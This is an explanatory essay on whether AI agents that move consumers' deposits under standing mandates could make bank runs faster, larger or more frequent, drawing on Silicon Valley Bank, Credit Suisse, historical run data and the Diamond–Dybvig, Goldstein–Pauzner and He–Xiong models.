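# Could consumer AI agents that manage deposits accelerate bank runs?

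## Bank runs, and software agents that can move a customer's money

A bank run happens when many depositors withdraw their money at once, because each fears that the bank will fail or that others will withdraw first. For most of the history of banking, depositors had to queue at a branch to do this. By 2023 they could do it from a phone. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and some already try to act inside bank accounts. Since 2024 several economists, central bankers and legislators have warned that if enough customers let such software move their deposits, a run that once took days could be over in minutes.

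### Why a bank cannot repay everyone at once

A balance sheet lists what a bank owns, its assets, and what it owes, its liabilities. The difference is equity, the owners' stake, which takes the first losses. Most of a bank's liabilities are deposits, which customers can withdraw on any day, while most of its assets are loans, which borrowers repay over years. The economist Johnson (2025), in *Written testimony of Simon Johnson*, calls this mismatch by its usual name, maturity transformation. The following example shows its consequences for an invented bank, with figures in millions of dollars.

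| Assets | | Liabilities and equity | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | Deposits | 92 |
| Government bonds | 20 | Equity | 8 |
| Loans | 70 | | |
| **Total** | **100** | **Total** | **100** |

On an ordinary day, 10 million in cash is plenty. One customer pays rent while another receives a salary, and across many accounts these payments mostly cancel out (Krogstrup, Sangill and von Sicard, 2024, *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs*). The bank is solvent, meaning its assets are worth more than its debts, and liquid, meaning it can pay whatever falls due today.

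Now suppose depositors ask for 30 million. The bank hands over its cash and sells its bonds, here at full price (Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had to sell bonds at a loss). It is still solvent, with 70 million in loans against 62 million in deposits, but it has nothing left that it can sell quickly without a loss. Depositors then ask for another 12 million. The bank has to sell loans within hours, in what is called a fire sale, to buyers who have no time to examine them and know that the bank has no choice. If they pay 60 cents on the dollar, the bank must sell loans worth 20 million to raise the 12 million, and the 8 million loss wipes out its equity.

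By then, depositors have withdrawn 42 million of the 92 million in deposits, or about 46 percent. This is the bank's tipping share, the fraction of deposits whose withdrawal leaves a previously solvent bank unable to repay the rest. If every depositor tried to withdraw, the bank could raise only 72 million in all, and the last 20 million of claims would go unpaid. So a customer who thinks the loans are sound still has a reason to withdraw early if she expects others to.

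If the same bank had a few weeks to find proper buyers, it might get 90 cents on the dollar for its loans. It would then raise 93 million, enough to pay every depositor in full. Krogstrup and colleagues likewise argue that slow withdrawals leave a bank time to find other funding or sell assets, while fast ones can make it fail before it does either. This is why people worry about software that could speed up withdrawals.

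Deposit insurance is one of governments' two main defences against bank runs. It promises customers their money back, up to a limit, if the bank fails. The US limit was $250,000 per depositor at each bank when Silicon Valley Bank failed. Deposits above the limit are uninsured, so customers can lose them. Steele (2025), a former Treasury official, told the House of Representatives that a run by uninsured depositors caused the 2023 bank failures, which were three of the four largest in US history.

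The other defence is the central bank acting as lender of last resort. It lends to a solvent bank that is short of cash and takes the bank's loans and bonds as security, so the bank does not have to sell them in a fire sale. In the United States, the Federal Reserve does this through its discount window. The loan has to arrive within the response window, the time between the first heavy withdrawals and the point at which help comes too late.

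Governments have not extended deposit insurance and emergency lending without limit because both have drawbacks. Krogstrup and colleagues note that very broad insurance could cost the public a great deal and would weaken a bank's reasons to be careful, and that generous emergency lending has similar problems. Requiring banks to keep all deposits in safe, liquid assets would effectively end runs, but it would also force banks to fund their lending some other way.

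### Fear or a better interest rate

Deposits also leave healthy banks when another bank pays more. Public discussion of AI agents often confuses this rate-driven outflow with a bank run. For example, *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?*, a note from the investment firm Apollo, is about yield despite its title. It describes how agents could soon move household cash out of checking accounts that pay 0.1 percent on average and into accounts that pay 3.3 to 5.0 percent. *“智能体银行挤兑”要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, quotes Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, warning that banks would lose the cheap deposits that fund their loans.

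That would hurt banks' profits and might make loans more expensive. But a saver looking for a better rate has no reason to move her money before other depositors do. The higher rate will probably still be available a few days later, and if she is slow she loses a little interest but keeps her deposit. Her bank can also respond by paying more. A depositor with uninsured money who expects her bank to fail faces a much larger loss, and a higher rate will not persuade her to stay.

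Moving deposits to earn higher interest can still contribute to a bank run. A bank that loses enough deposits to competitors may have to sell assets at a loss, and news of the loss can frighten the customers who stayed. Software that a customer has authorized to move money for better rates also has the access it would need to withdraw that money from a failing bank.

### Four degrees of delegation

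A deposit agent is AI software that can move a customer's deposits between accounts on the customer's behalf. How much it matters in a run depends on how much the customer has handed over. A brief that Todd Phillips wrote for the Roosevelt Institute in September 2024, *The Risks of Generative AI Agents to Financial Services*, separates AI that feeds into a human decision, AI that decides together with a human, and AI that decides for one. For deposits a slightly finer scale is useful:

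1. The agent advises. It tells the customer that her money would earn more, or be safer, at another bank.
2. The agent prepares a transfer. It fills in the account and the amount, and the customer logs in and sends the money herself.
3. The agent executes after approval. The customer says yes to this particular transfer and the software does the rest.
4. The agent executes under a standing mandate, a permission that the customer gave in advance and that lets it act without asking each time.

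An agent can withdraw a customer's money without waiting for her only if it has a standing mandate. Otherwise, the money stays put until she reads the agent's message and approves the withdrawal. Thousands of customers will do that at different hours, and some never will. Under a standing mandate, the customer agrees to a condition in advance, and the agent starts to move money when a particular signal reaches a set level. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, described this case to the trade publication Banking Dive in June 2026. He imagined everyone having a personal agent with "standing orders" to pull their money out at even a rumour about their bank.

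Weaker forms of delegation also carry risk. An alert that reaches a hundred thousand phones in the same minute could well start a run, but the run's speed would still depend on how quickly people moved their money.

The number of people who use AI for their finances is therefore a poor measure of the danger. A better one is the delegated share, the fraction of a bank's deposits that agents can move under standing mandates. In the invented bank above, agents with mandates covering 10 percent of deposits could withdraw 9.2 million in a minute, and the bank would pay it from cash. To break the bank on their own, they would need mandates covering about 46 percent. Below that share, the bank would break only if their withdrawals frightened other depositors into following.

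### How the warning developed

Krogstrup and two colleagues at Denmark's central bank published an early version of this argument in the IMF's magazine in March 2024. They expected future tools to reallocate deposits across banks "automatically and instantly", based on the customer's criteria, such as the interest rate or the perceived safety of the bank. They doubted that identity checks would prevent this, because once a customer has uploaded her documents and a mandate, the software may be able to deal with several banks and open the accounts for her. They concluded tentatively that it was "possible to imagine" runs becoming significantly more frequent.

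Phillips's brief for the Roosevelt Institute added that agents built on similar algorithms and training data may react to the same conditions in nearly identical ways. This is called herding, which means that many agents take the same action at about the same time, whether or not they communicate. The brief also pointed out that if a few companies supply most agents, one technical fault or security breach could affect a large part of the population. According to Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025), Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, also raised herding in February 2025, but his concern was market volatility.

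The claim came up in the House of Representatives on December 11, 2025, at a session that staff had planned around capital rules for banks, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *December 11, 2025, Subcommittee on Financial Institutions Hearing* (2025). Johnson, a Nobel laureate at MIT and one of five witnesses, devoted a section of his testimony to AI. He argued that the "speed and variety of bank runs" will only increase as AI spreads, and that the world may end up with between two and five truly powerful models, which all informed investors will try to use. His evidence on runs was Silicon Valley Bank, where social media and digital banking were enough to make the run extraordinarily fast. He was using AI as a new reason for banks to fund themselves with more equity, which the council he co-chairs had urged for over a decade. The reason may still be valid, but his testimony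 includes no estimate of how much faster a run would be.

At a hearing in March 2026, Foster said runs "at the speed of an AI" could happen in minutes, according to the newsletter Nimitz Tech (2026). On June 4 he told the heads of the federal banking agencies that agents would have made the run on Silicon Valley Bank take "not 40 hours, but 40 minutes or 40 seconds". His time ran out before any of them could reply, as Rev's transcript, *Federal Reserve and FDIC Hearing*, shows. These figures are rhetorical, but his proposal to Banking Dive was more concrete. He said that only the Federal Reserve's discount window can stop a run on a medium-sized bank, and that the Fed cannot do that with financial reports that are three months old. He wants regulators to see each bank's pledgeable assets in real time, including at 2 a.m. on a Sunday.

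The most senior warning came from Barr, a Fed governor who no longer held the supervision post, in Milan on November 16, 2026. His speech, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026), was his fourth on AI in a year. According to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), he worried that a bank may be unable to tell whether a customer authorised an agent in a retail account, and that even legitimate agents could act fast enough to accelerate runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) adds that an agent might move a deposit automatically when it detects a difference in yield or a sign of financial strain.

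The Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報 reports in *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026) that Barr said agents could shorten a bank run to minutes. It says he also asked for protections, including proof of the customer's explicit consent to specific actions and technical limits on what an agent can do.

Reuters reported the speech alongside a Fed survey in which 87 percent of contacts named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. The respondents worried about cyberattacks, complex financing of AI companies and a fall in share prices if AI earnings disappoint, so the figure should not count as support for the claim about runs.

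Six weeks before Barr spoke, Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reported that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make it unlikely that an agent such as Meta's Muse will soon move consumers' deposits out of their banks. Both the warnings and the doubts are forecasts.

### What "accelerate" could mean

Krogstrup and colleagues warned of more frequent runs, while Foster and Barr were mainly concerned with faster ones. Runs could also become larger if agents moved deposits that customers would otherwise have left in place.

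Faster, larger and more frequent runs would do different kinds of damage. If a quarter of the invented bank's deposits left in 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, the bank could still pay, provided it could sell its bonds that quickly. The extra speed would make the bank fail only if withdrawals exceeded what it could raise at once and help would have arrived in time during a slower run. A larger run is dangerous at any speed because it can push withdrawals past the tipping share. Runs could become more frequent if the agents' triggers were so sensitive that false rumours set them off, though many of these runs might be small enough for a bank to survive.

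Agents could even make bank runs less frequent. Krogstrup and colleagues include the customer's wish to spread money across banks among their criteria. A customer whose agent keeps every balance below the insurance limit has much less reason to run.

### The claim in five premises

In its strong form, the claim that deposit agents could turn a run of days into one of minutes needs all of the following to hold:

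1. Withdrawals can be fast. Payment systems and banks' own software let a large part of a bank's deposits leave within hours or less.
2. Inertia now steadies banks. Many depositors stay put because they do not notice trouble or cannot be bothered to act, and agents would remove that inertia.
3. Agents would act alike. Many of them would withdraw from the same bank at about the same moment.
4. Agents can reach the money. Customers grant standing mandates over enough deposits, and banks let the software carry out the transfers.
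5. Safeguards are too slow. Banks, insurers and central banks could not respond before the tipping share had gone.

If agents act differently from one another, their withdrawals will be spread out over time, more like those a bank sees in an ordinary bad week. If few customers give agents standing mandates to move their money, agents will have little effect on runs even if the other premises hold. If the central bank can lend within minutes, a large emergency loan may keep the bank open even in a very fast run.

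The items on the list are also in some tension. The stronger the evidence that people with phones can already empty a bank before anyone can help, the less harm extra speed could add. The case against deposit agents would then rest mostly on whether they would cause larger or more frequent runs, which depends on whether they would move the deposits that stayed put in 2023.

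## How fast deposits left Silicon Valley Bank, Credit Suisse and earlier failed banks

On March 9, 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw roughly a quarter of its deposits in about eight hours. Johnson and Foster both based their warnings about AI on that day, but it is an awkward basis for a claim about consumers. Most of the money belonged to businesses, and large businesses had been able to run on a bank electronically since at least 1984.

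### Silicon Valley Bank, March 8 to 10, 2023

Silicon Valley Bank held the cash of technology start-ups. Companies backed by venture capital owned more than half of its deposits, and about 94 percent of deposits were uninsured, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of its April 2023 review. The bank had put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost market value when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, the paper losses on bonds it meant to keep until maturity had reached about $15.2 billion, nearly as much as its $15.5 billion of equity, according to the Fed inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

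On March 8, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion by issuing shares. The same day, Silvergate, a bank for cryptocurrency firms, announced that it would wind down. Hewlett (2023), then California's bank regulator, told the Senate in *Testimony of Clothilde V. Hewlett* that messages about a run multiplied on social media, private message boards and apps, and that many venture capital investors suggested that companies withdraw their money. Silicon Valley Bank's managers had assumed that customers would stay because they were loyal.

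Withdrawals from Silicon Valley Bank accelerated from the morning of March 9, 2023, into the afternoon. The bank warned California's bank regulator that it might be unable to meet its customers' demands, and it tried and failed to borrow more that day. At the close of business, its cash balance was minus $958 million. By then, customers had asked to withdraw about $42 billion of the bank's $166 billion in deposits. The regulator found that the bank had paid out about $36 billion, or 22 percent of deposits, and that another $6 billion was still in the queue when the bank closed, though many reports describe the full $42 billion as withdrawn.

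Overnight, Silicon Valley Bank told its supervisors that it expected more than $100 billion in further withdrawals on March 10, 2023. California's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation took possession of the bank at 8:39 that morning, Pacific time, before most of that money could leave. If those withdrawals had gone through, customers would have taken out more than four-fifths of all deposits in two days.

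Withdrawal requests of $42 billion over eight hours average $5.25 billion an hour, or about 3 percent of deposits each hour. Foster's "40 hours" is roughly the time from the bank's announcement to its closure, so his comparison with 40 minutes overstates how long the heavy withdrawals took. If customers had requested the $42 billion in 40 minutes, requests would have averaged a little over $1 billion a minute. Fedwire, the Fed's system for large transfers, could probably have carried the payments, since it settles more than $4 trillion on an average day.

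Unlike the hypothetical bank described earlier, Silicon Valley Bank may not have been sound when its run began, because its paper losses were nearly as large as its equity. Its depositors had good reason to be afraid. A slower run would have given the bank more time to borrow, but it would not have reduced those losses.

### Credit Suisse, October 2022 and March 2023

Customers pulled their money from Credit Suisse in two waves five months apart. The first began in early October 2022, when an Australian journalist tweeted about the collapse of a globally important bank. The tweet set off speculation about Credit Suisse, which had been through years of losses and scandals, and customers withdrew huge sums, according to the Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024). The outflow was acute in October and eased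 in November and December, according to remarks by the director of FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, in finews.asia's *How Credit Suisse Became a Dead Bank Walking*.

Credit Suisse had entered the autumn with comfortable reserves of liquid assets and met the regulatory requirements. But FINMA's chair, Marlene Amstad, said it survived October only because FINMA had made it hold extra reserves since 2020, according to the Yale New Bagehot Project's *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity*. A significant part of the assets that counted as emergency liquidity was not really available for an emergency, because the bank needed them for ordinary payments during the day.

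The second wave came in March 2023. Credit Suisse had no links to the American banks that were failing, but its share price fell with those of other European banks. On March 15 the chairman of the Saudi National Bank, a large shareholder, said publicly that it would invest no more. Outflows intensified again, and overnight Credit Suisse asked the Swiss National Bank for emergency cash to stay solvent. On March 19 its rival UBS agreed to take it over. In an article headlined "Another 100 Billion, Gone", finews.asia reported that Credit Suisse would not have lasted another day.

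FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) calls Credit Suisse's outflows a "digital bank run", meaning that digital communication worsened outflows that were already rapid. The Swiss National Bank concluded that existing liquidity rules were inadequate for the scale and pace of the withdrawals, according to PYMNTS's *Swiss National Bank Says Credit Suisse Crisis Revealed Regulations’ Shortcomings*. But only the last stage of the run was similar in speed to Silicon Valley Bank's. Credit Suisse requested emergency cash less than a day after the chairman's remark, following a loss of confidence that had taken years.

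### Seven American runs compared

*Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (St. Louis Fed, 2023), by Jonathan Rose of the Federal Reserve, compiles figures on the most severe American runs since the Great Depression. The table below uses these figures, and its last column divides each outflow by the number of business days it took. For Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, which both failed in March 2023, the table counts only the first day. Another 62 percent of deposits were due to leave Silicon Valley Bank on the next business day, and another 9 percent were due to leave Signature.

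| Bank | Start of run | Uninsured deposits (%) | Outflow (%) | Duration | Average outflow per business day (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | May 1984 | 85 | 30 | 7 business days | 4.3 |
| Washington Mutual | September 2008 | 26 | 10.1 | 12 business days | 0.8 |
| Wachovia | September 2008 | 39 | 4.4 | 15 business days | 0.3 |
| Silvergate | November 2022 | 89 | 52 | about a week | about 10 |
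| Silicon Valley Bank | March 2023 | 94 | 25 | 1 day | 25 |
| Signature | March 2023 | 90 | 20 | 1 day | 20 |
| First Republic | March 2023 | 68 | 57 | 5 to 10 business days | 6 to 11 |

Banks lost deposits faster on their worst days than the averages suggest. First Republic lost about 14 percent of its deposits on the first day and 23 percent on the next business day. Washington Mutual lost $2.8 billion, or about 1.5 percent of its deposits, on its worst day. At the time, bank regulators considered a loss of around 2 percent in a day a stress scenario. Supervisors feared that Citibank might lose deposits at that rate in 2008 and noted that an outflow of 7.2 percent would use up its available cash.

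The bank runs of 2023 were more than ten times as fast as those of 2008, but how fast a bank lost deposits on the first day did not determine how soon it failed. First Republic lost a larger share of its deposits than Silicon Valley Bank had actually paid out by the time it closed, yet First Republic stayed open until the start of May.

### Who withdrew in March 2023

When depositors move money to another bank, the Federal Reserve keeps a record of the payment. In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024) used these confidential records to identify which banks suffered runs in March 2023. The records covered payments through Fedwire and the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a slower system that carries salaries, bill payments and most transfers that households make online.

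For each of 663 banks that used Fedwire regularly, they calculated a daily score:

z = (n − μ) / σ

Here n is the net amount the bank received that day, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that amount over the year to February 2023. Cipriani and colleagues counted a bank as suffering a run if its score fell below −5 on any day from March 9 to March 14. For example, a bank with an average net inflow of zero and a standard deviation of $20 million would need a net outflow of more than $100 million in a day. Fewer than 0.2 percent of daily scores in the preceding year were that low. To avoid false alarms, they also excluded any bank that had scored below −5 during that year.

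"Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time" identifies 22 banks that had runs in March 2023. Five had one on Friday, March 10, and 19 on Monday, March 13, including some that had runs on both days. A few lost as much as 10 percent of their assets in a day. The dollar value of payments sent by the 22 banks was about three times larger than normal, but the number of payments was only about 20 percent larger, so a fairly small group of customers must have moved very large sums. At Signature Bank, 1,600 withdrawals averaging $11.6 million each removed a fifth of deposits.

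Cipriani and colleagues then repeated the exercise with ACH payments and found almost no sign of a run by households. The ACH data cover only the Fed's own service, which handles roughly 60 percent of such payments by value. A slower household run might have followed at other banks if the authorities had not guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature on Sunday, March 12. Large depositors kept withdrawing on Monday despite the guarantee.

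Only two banks failed in those days, so most banks that suffered a run survived, mainly by borrowing. Among those for which Cipriani and colleagues had weekly balance sheets, the median bank lost deposits worth 4.0 percent of its assets and increased its borrowing by 4.5 percent. By the end of June, the average survivor had made up the lost deposits relative to other banks, though it had to pay much higher interest to do so.

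### Did phones and social media cause the speed?

Regulators quickly linked the speed of the 2023 runs to technology. Barr said in April 2023 that social media, a closely networked group of depositors and technology together "may have fundamentally changed the speed of bank runs", Legal Dive reported. Hewlett's department concluded more firmly that social media and digital banking pose new risks to the financial system. It noted that the first fully functional banking app appeared in 2011, and that the largest liquidity failures of the 2008 crisis took weeks, while Silicon Valley Bank's took a day.

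That comparison doesn't account for uninsured deposits, which made up about a quarter of deposits at Washington Mutual and 94 percent at Silicon Valley Bank. Even without smartphones, one would expect a faster run at Silicon Valley Bank because a larger share of its deposits was at risk.

Rose's main evidence against the technological explanation is the 1984 run on Continental Illinois, then about the eighth-largest American bank. As early as 1977, a bank with a computer link to the Fed could wire funds in a few minutes. By 1980, Continental offered corporate customers software for moving money around the world from their own computer terminals. Irvine Sprague, an official at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits, later wrote that the lobby was calm during the run, while employees in the wire room, some of whom cried, saw the money leaving the bank.

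Smaller customers had to wait a little longer in those days. In the 1970s, a cheque took just under two days to clear on average. Rose estimates that later technology could speed up a small depositor's withdrawal by a few hours to a day or two. He found little sign that depositors in 1984 or 2008 waited several days because they had no faster way to move their money.

Uninsured deposits do not fully explain the difference either. They made up 85 percent of Continental's total, not far below Silicon Valley Bank's share, yet Continental lost about 4 percent a day. Rose attributes the remaining difference mostly to ties among depositors. Continental's corporate customers came from many parts of the economy, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's start-ups shared the same investors, heard the same advice and talked to one another. At Silvergate and Signature, cryptocurrency firms paid each other in real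 time through the banks' own networks. These firms were used to moving money instantly, and at Silvergate they could probably see when others stopped doing business there.

The balances were also very concentrated. Signature's 60 largest depositors held about 40 percent of its deposits, and the four largest held about 15 percent. When deposits are this concentrated, withdrawals by a few depositors can start a run.

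*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (2023), by Anthony Cookson and four co-authors, provides some direct evidence for the role of social media, using Twitter activity around Silicon Valley Bank's collapse. According to a summary by Hewlett's department, banks with more exposure to social media beforehand suffered larger stock market losses during the run period, even after allowing for losses on their assets and for uninsured deposits. Social media also amplified the effect of those weaknesses. Within the day, negative tweets coincided with falls in the share price.

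But Cookson and colleagues measured share prices, and a falling share price is an unreliable sign of a run. Cipriani and colleagues found that only nine of the 30 banks whose shares had fallen by more than 20 percent suffered one. Their findings give some support to the idea that public news coordinates depositors. Banks with publicly traded shares were more likely to have a run, and on the days of the runs, falls in share prices and outflows went together. But the investors who tweeted about a bank may not have been the depositors who withdrew their money.

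Benmelech, Yang and Zator come closer to measuring withdrawals. Their 2023 work, which Cipriani and colleagues also describe, found that banks with fewer branches and more spending on information technology lost more deposits in the first quarter of 2023. Quarterly figures don't show whether the money left in an hour or a month, and depositors may have moved some of it to earn higher interest.

The households that had gained most from banking apps hardly took part in the March runs, and the businesses that did run had been able to wire money electronically for decades. Phone payments are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the speed. But phones also let a few investors message hundreds of companies in an evening, which would have taken much longer in 1984. The effect of the messages is hard to separate from that of the network, and the Fed's review of Silicon Valley Bank describes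 this kind of breakdown as "quite difficult from a single event".

### The four stages of a withdrawal

A depositor leaves a bank in four stages: she receives a signal that something is wrong, decides to withdraw, instructs her bank, and waits for the payment to settle. The timing of the March runs gives a rough estimate of how long each stage took for a business with uninsured deposits. The last column is an estimate for a deposit agent with a standing mandate.

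| Stage | Business depositor in March 2023 | Deposit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Minutes to a night | Seconds, if it monitors the news |
| Decision | Hours, for some a whole weekend | Seconds |
| Instruction | Minutes with an account elsewhere, longer without one | Seconds with an account elsewhere |
| Settlement | Minutes by Fedwire, up to two days by ACH | No change |

The time estimates for the signal and the decision come from the gaps between events. Silicon Valley Bank made its announcement on March 8, and the heavy withdrawals came the next day. On March 10, outflows from the five affected banks were concentrated in the hours after the FDIC announced that Silicon Valley Bank had failed, so their customers needed at most hours to react. Customers of the banks that had runs on Monday had the whole weekend to decide. Cipriani and colleagues found that Monday's payments were spread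 over the day, whereas they would have bunched at the start if customers had decided and lined up their transfers by Sunday. This suggests that many depositors were still deciding on Monday.

Some depositors may have waited because they first had to open an account at another bank. On Friday the money went mostly to the largest banks, where big companies probably already had accounts. On Monday it spread more evenly. An agent could avoid this delay if the customer already had a second account or, as Krogstrup and colleagues suggested, if the agent could open one for her.

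An agent could cut the time a large business takes to empty its account after bad news from hours to minutes, because the slow part was deciding to withdraw, not sending the wire. Households would also save the most time on the decision, but a payment through ACH would still take up to two days. Households could withdraw their deposits within minutes only if their agents could send wires or other instant payments.

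Slow settlement delays the loss of cash, but it does not necessarily save the bank. Most of the $100 billion that customers wanted from Silicon Valley Bank on March 10 never left, and the authorities closed the bank anyway. A bank that received a million ACH orders in one minute would know it was in serious trouble well before they settled. It would have a day or two to find cash, time that Silicon Valley Bank did not have.

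An AI agent would also have to interpret rumours. The tweet that preceded the first wave of withdrawals from Credit Suisse referred to a globally important bank, and people had to guess which one. An agent that reacted to every such rumour would also have moved money out of several sound banks. One that waited until the bank was named and the news confirmed might have reacted later than many people.

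### What business runs can tell us about consumers

A consumer run as fast as those of March 2023 would involve many more, smaller withdrawals. If the $18.6 billion that left Signature had belonged to households moving $10,000 each, the bank would have had to process nearly 1.9 million withdrawals instead of 1,600. That is more than twice as many transfers as Fedwire settles on an average day, so most would have had to go through systems built for small payments.

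Most households also have less reason to run, since their balances are below the insurance limit. Washington Mutual is the most useful precedent, because insurance covered 74 percent of its deposits and its customers could already withdraw online or at cash machines. It lost 10.1 percent of its deposits in 16 days. If agents had moved all of that money on the first day, the outflow would have been several times larger than the stress scenario of the time, but less than half of what Silicon Valley Bank's customers requested in a day. To match Silicon Valley Bank, agents would also have had to move deposits that Washington Mutual's customers left in place.

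The run on First Republic doesn't settle whether wealthy households can withdraw as fast as companies, because little is known about who withdrew. The bank lost 57 percent of its deposits, and businesses had held 63 percent, so in principle businesses could account for the whole loss.

Agents would make households more like Silicon Valley Bank's customers in two ways. A company with millions in the bank can pay someone to monitor its cash, and an agent would do the same for a household. Start-ups also shared investors who told them when to withdraw their money. Households have no such common adviser now, but a few widely used AI models could come close to being one. Neither change would give insured customers more to lose, so both would matter more to small firms that keep payroll money above the insurance limit and have no finance department to monitor the bank.

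## When withdrawing becomes the best choice: models of deposit flight

Whether a depositor should withdraw depends partly on what other depositors will do, and she usually has to decide before she knows. Since the early 1980s, economists have used game-theoretic models to explain why people may run on a bank that could have repaid them all. Simple arithmetic then gives a rough idea of how many deposits AI agents would have to control to bring a bank down.

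### Staying and running can both be self-fulfilling

Most of this work starts from *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, by Diamond and Dybvig (1983). In *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (2007), Diamond explained the model with an example in which 100 people each deposit $1. The bank puts the money into a project that everyone knows will pay $2 per dollar if the bank leaves it until the end, but only $1 if the bank stops it halfway.

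Depositors don't know in advance when they will need their money. A quarter of them will need it halfway through, and the rest can wait. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws halfway and about $1.81 to anyone who waits until the end. Cautious people prefer this to owning a piece of the project because they get more if they need the money early.

Suppose everyone expects only the 25 people who need money to withdraw. The bank pays them $32 and leaves $68 in the project, which grows to $136, or about $1.81 for each of the other 75. They do better by waiting, so they wait, and the expectation comes true.

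Suppose instead that everyone expects everyone else to withdraw. The bank can raise $100 by stopping the whole project, which is enough to pay 78 people $1.28 each. Anyone who waits will get nothing, while anyone who tries to withdraw will probably be paid. So everyone tries to withdraw, and this expectation comes true as well. Both outcomes are equilibria, because no one could do better by acting differently, given what the others do.

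A depositor who can wait therefore needs a forecast. If a fraction f of all depositors withdraws halfway, each person who waits receives, in dollars:

2 × (1 − 1.28f) / (1 − f)

If half of depositors withdraw, waiting pays $1.44, which is still more than the $1.28 from withdrawing. If 60 percent withdraw, waiting pays only $1.16. The two choices pay the same when 56.25 percent withdraw, so a depositor should withdraw if she expects a larger share to do so.

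Getting from 25 percent to 56 percent takes a large change in expectations. Diamond argued that this requires an event that nearly all depositors see and believe the others have seen, such as a newspaper story that the bank is doing badly. The story can start a run even if many readers know that it is wrong, because each of them may expect the others to act on it. A deposit agent that checked a rumour and found it false could still serve its customer best by withdrawing, if it had reason to expect other agents to act on the rumour.

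The bank could rule out runs by paying only $1 to people who withdraw early. But then a deposit would be no better than owning part of the project directly, and the bank would serve no purpose in the model.

In Diamond and Dybvig's model, all depositors decide whether to withdraw in the same middle period, and the bank serves them in random order. The result is the same whether that period lasts a week or a second, so the model would predict no difference if agents made every depositor equally fast. The model also doesn't give the probability of a run. Diamond and Dybvig attribute runs to a shift in expectations that "could depend on almost anything". Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, object that bank supervisors cannot measure such a cause or test a bank against it.

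### How private signals produce a single cut-off

Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, found a way to calculate that probability. In their version the project can fail. A number θ between 0 and 1 describes the state of the economy, and a higher θ makes the project more likely to pay. Depositors cannot see θ, but each receives a private signal:

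θᵢ = θ + εᵢ

The error εᵢ is small and differs from person to person. If θ is 0.50, one depositor might see 0.52 and another 0.49.

When θ is very low, the project will probably fail, so a depositor should withdraw even if everyone else who can wait does wait. When θ is very high, she should stay whatever the others do. A depositor whose signal is just above the very low range knows that many others probably have signals inside that range and will withdraw regardless, so she should withdraw too. A depositor with a slightly higher signal can reason in the same way about her, and so on upwards. Similar reasoning works downwards from the very high range. Goldstein and Pauzner proved that only one cut-off is consistent with this reasoning. Depositors who can wait withdraw if their signal is below the cut-off and stay if it is above.

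Every value of θ is equally likely in their model, so when the errors are tiny, the probability of a run is about equal to the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.3, a run happens about 30 percent of the time. Many of these runs are still panics. When θ is just below the cut-off, depositors withdraw only because they expect others to.

A simplified calculation shows where the cut-off comes from. A depositor whose signal is exactly at the cut-off can't tell whether she is more or less pessimistic than the others, so she treats every level of withdrawals as equally likely. Suppose the bank fails if more than a share s of deposits leaves. She then gives it a probability s of surviving. If staying is worth g to her when the bank survives and costs her ℓ when it fails, she is indifferent when:

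s × g = (1 − s) × ℓ, which gives s = ℓ / (g + ℓ)

If a failure would cost a depositor 10 cents on the dollar, and staying is worth 5 cents in interest and avoided trouble, she will stay only if the bank could survive losing two-thirds of its deposits. Many real banks could not survive that without help. They keep their deposits because most depositors are insured, pay little attention or expect the central bank to lend.

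An agent would make moving money much easier. If that reduced the value of staying to 1 cent, the depositor would stay only at a bank that could survive losing 91 percent of its deposits. So agents could expose more banks to runs by making withdrawals easier, even if nobody withdrew any faster.

In Goldstein and Pauzner's model, as in Diamond and Dybvig's, all depositors decide whether to withdraw on the same date. The model gives the probability of a run, but not whether it would take minutes or days.

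### How later withdrawals matter now

*Dynamic Debt Runs* (He and Xiong, 2009) models a firm that funds long-term assets with short-term loans, as investment banks did before the 2008 crisis. The loans come due on different dates, so only a few creditors decide at any moment whether to renew. Everyone can see the firm's financial health, which changes randomly over time.

A creditor who renews today can't leave until her new loan comes due. Before then, the firm's health may worsen and other creditors may refuse to renew, which could force the firm to sell its assets at a loss. She therefore renews only if the firm is healthy enough to leave her a margin of safety. The other creditors do the same, and each wants a larger margin because the others are cautious. He and Xiong call this a preemptive "rat race".

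The race among creditors stops at a single level of firm health, below which they don't renew their loans, because renewing a loan to a very healthy firm is best whatever the others do. This threshold can be so high that creditors sometimes leave even though the firm could repay all of them by selling its assets today. When He and Xiong made all the loans come due at once, they found two self-fulfilling outcomes, as in Diamond and Dybvig's model.

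This model does say how long a firm lasts. If every creditor refuses to renew, the firm survives on average for:

1 / (k × δ) years

Here δ is the number of times a typical loan comes due each year, and k measures how unreliable the firm's emergency credit is. If k is 5 and loans last three months on average, the firm survives about 18 days. With one-day loans, it survives less than five hours.

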